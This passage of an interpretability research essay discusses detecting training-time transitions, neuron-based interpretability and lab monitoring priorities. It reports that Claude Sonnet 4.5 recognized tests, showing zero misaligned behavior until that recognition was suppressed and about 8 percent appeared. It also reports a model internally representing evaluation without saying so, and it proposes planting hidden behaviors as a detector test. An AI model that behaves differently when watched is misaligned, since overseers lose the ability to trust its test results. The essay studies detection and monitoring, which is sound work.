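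Where possible, rerunning part of the training is a good way to fill the gaps between checkpoints. A researcher could scan the public checkpoints, choose a suspicious gap, restart from the checkpoint before it and save the weights much more often. Repeating 1,000 of Pythia's 143,000 steps takes only 0.7 percent of the full run's compute. To reproduce the original run, the researcher also needs the optimizer's internal state and the order of the training data. Rerunning can't help with a temporary change that left no trace in the checkpoints on either side, because the researcher would have no reason to choose that gap.

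A developer can choose the spacing between checkpoints in advance, but storage limits how close together they can be. At two bytes per weight, saving a model with a billion weights at every one of 143,000 steps would take 286 terabytes. The developer could instead run the detector during training and delete most checkpoints afterwards, but would have to keep recent ones until the detector had processed them.

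### Changes too small to stand out

When Timaeus launched in 2023, a commenter suspected that a detector of transitions would go off constantly, and that only understanding the transitions would help with alignment. A coauthor of the superposition experiments replied that it was too early to know how many transitions a large language model goes through. If there are many, they probably range in size from large ones, like the formation of induction heads, to small ones, like a network's first use of superposition to store a particular feature.

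On this view, small transitions won't overwhelm researchers because they are hard to detect. Finding them would take more sophisticated instruments, just as studying matter at very short distances does. Researchers would start with the large transitions and move to smaller ones as far as their compute allowed.

According to the same reply, this could fail because everything that matters for alignment might be much harder to detect than the few large transitions that are easy to find without new methods. The commenter then proposed that the large transitions might correspond to important gains in capability, such as the ability to reason in steps, and the person replying agreed that this was the idea. Detectors would then be useful for tracking capabilities, but a model's aims could still change with little change in what it can do.

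Later measurements give some support to the worry. In the second layer of the small language model, the induction pattern accounts for only 0.4 percent of the variation in susceptibilities, even though induction is the best-known large transition. A rarer structure in a much larger model could easily account for even less.

Random error can hide a small change in the LLC curve for a whole model. Suppose the estimated LLC is 10,000 with a random error of 1 percent, or 100, and a new circuit raises the LLC by 20. A researcher would need 100 times as many independent samples to reduce the error to 10, half the size of the change.

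The same change is a larger share of a refined LLC, but someone has to choose the component or the text. A program could try every choice, for example by following each of the 510 susceptibility clusters through 154 checkpoints. That gives 78,540 readings, and if one reading in a thousand looks unusual by chance, about 79 would be false alarms. POLCA is a more direct way to look for small changes, but it needs frequent checkpoints and directions from the Hessian.

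Nobody knows how large the changes that matter for alignment are, so this evidence alone is not enough reason to give up on detecting small changes.

 

### When interpretation becomes cheap

Triage saves the most effort when interpretation is slow manual work. In late 2026, several groups argued that much of this work is easier than researchers had thought, because a language model's individual neurons are interpretable. A neuron here is a unit in the blocks that process each token position separately. For years, researchers had mostly avoided studying single neurons because many appear to respond to unrelated things.

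Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, for the interpretability company Goodfire. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent, so its performance depends mostly on the strong activations. The group then had AI research agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is a lenient test, because even a vague description can rule out most random text. In a harder test, the descriptions predicted strong activations token by token well enough to undo 73 percent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

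In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, also from Goodfire, Cammarata presents a broader argument as a working hypothesis. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. The figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

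Cammarata also watched neurons develop during training. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If most neurons develop by adding related cases like this, much of a network's structure may build up without any marked transition. The 2023 agenda lists this as one way its approach could fail. In that case, a researcher would do better to follow readable neurons through the checkpoints than to wait for a boundary.

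Work from Anthropic's fellows program supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2*, they compared each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviors that the finetuning had hidden.

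That comparison is close to the one needed for triage after a detector flags an interval, because both involve looking for what changed between two versions of a model. It should work best when the versions are similar enough for neurons to keep their identities, as they are before and after finetuning. Two checkpoints from early pretraining may differ too much.

Other tools describe a model's internal state in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to turn an activation into a description and another to rebuild the activation from that description. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as an evaluation but its output did not mention this. The training rewards accurate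 reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful explanations, so the researchers checked these cases by other methods. Using the method on a training run would require training a new pair of models for each checkpoint or showing that one pair works for many checkpoints.

It is also uncertain how far the results on neurons extend. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether Goodfire's techniques apply to models with unpublished architectures, though at least some of the work probably transfers.

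Triage is less useful when interpretation is cheap, but it may still be worthwhile. Suppose a model has a million neurons and an agent can describe each one for a cent. Describing them all costs $10,000 per checkpoint, so 154 checkpoints cost $1.54 million and ten cost $100,000. Choosing the right ten would still save a lot of money, but the savings would be in compute rather than a researcher's time. The detector would also have to work better than simple shortcuts, such as describing the finished model's neurons once and returning only to those whose weights changed most.

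Automation also makes a detector's mistakes less serious and easier to count. A false alarm matters much less when it takes up an hour of an agent's time instead of a week of a researcher's. Agents could interpret a large random sample of unflagged intervals, which would give a first real estimate of how much a detector misses.

### What the large laboratories are looking for

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from the open-ended understanding that first motivated this work, and no longer aims for complete reverse-engineering. The team now works directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. It tries simple methods first and measures progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tasks used to check whether a method is getting closer to the real goal.

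Their main example is an Anthropic audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior in tests had dropped to zero, but the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed that recognition inside the model, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The work began with a named problem in a particular model, whereas a skill-agnostic detector does not require anyone to specify a problem in advance.

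The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them largely by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few features. It reports that it learned little from this about whether the method was useful, and far more from proxy tasks. Consistent chains and smooth LLC curves could mislead people who build detectors in the same way. As a proxy task for a detector, organizers might add text that teaches a hidden behavior during a few thousand steps of a large run, without telling the people doing the scan which steps. Because the organizers know when they added the text, they could also check whether the detector missed the change.

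In the comments, one critic objected that choosing research by its expected impact steers people away from breakthroughs, which often come from curiosity and are hard to justify in advance. Others replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The objection partly applies to detectors, since nobody knows in advance what they will find. It supports exploring them, but a developer deciding how to monitor an expensive run needs evidence that they work.

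Timaeus has also broadened its work. Its review lists two projects with the UK AI Security Institute. One tries to distinguish memorization from generalization in test results, and the other studies how far someone could compress a model's weights to steal them. Neither project obviously requires scanning a training run.

Anthropic's current priorities are closer to the original purpose of triage. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's safety work increasingly depends on interpretability. Its researchers want to explain misaligned behavior, detect it during training and use, and predict how further training will affect a model's alignment. Part of the reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning.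 The team therefore wants to monitor activations directly.

The summary of Lindsey's post lists monitoring for misalignment that a model does not verbalize, finding the root causes of unwanted behavior, and basic science of model cognition and generalization. It does not list skill-agnostic detection, although the basic science could use it. Monitoring activations for misalignment is closer to hypothesis-driven probing, since someone has already decided what kind of thing to look for.

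In root-cause analysis, investigators will often want to know when in training a behavior arose. Once they can name the behavior, they can date it without a detector by testing the middle checkpoint, keeping the half of the run in which the behavior must have appeared, and repeating. With 154 checkpoints, this takes at most eight tests, as long as the behavior appears once and then stays. If it comes and goes, the search can settle on the wrong date, and the investigators would have to test every checkpoint or use a detector to decide where to look.
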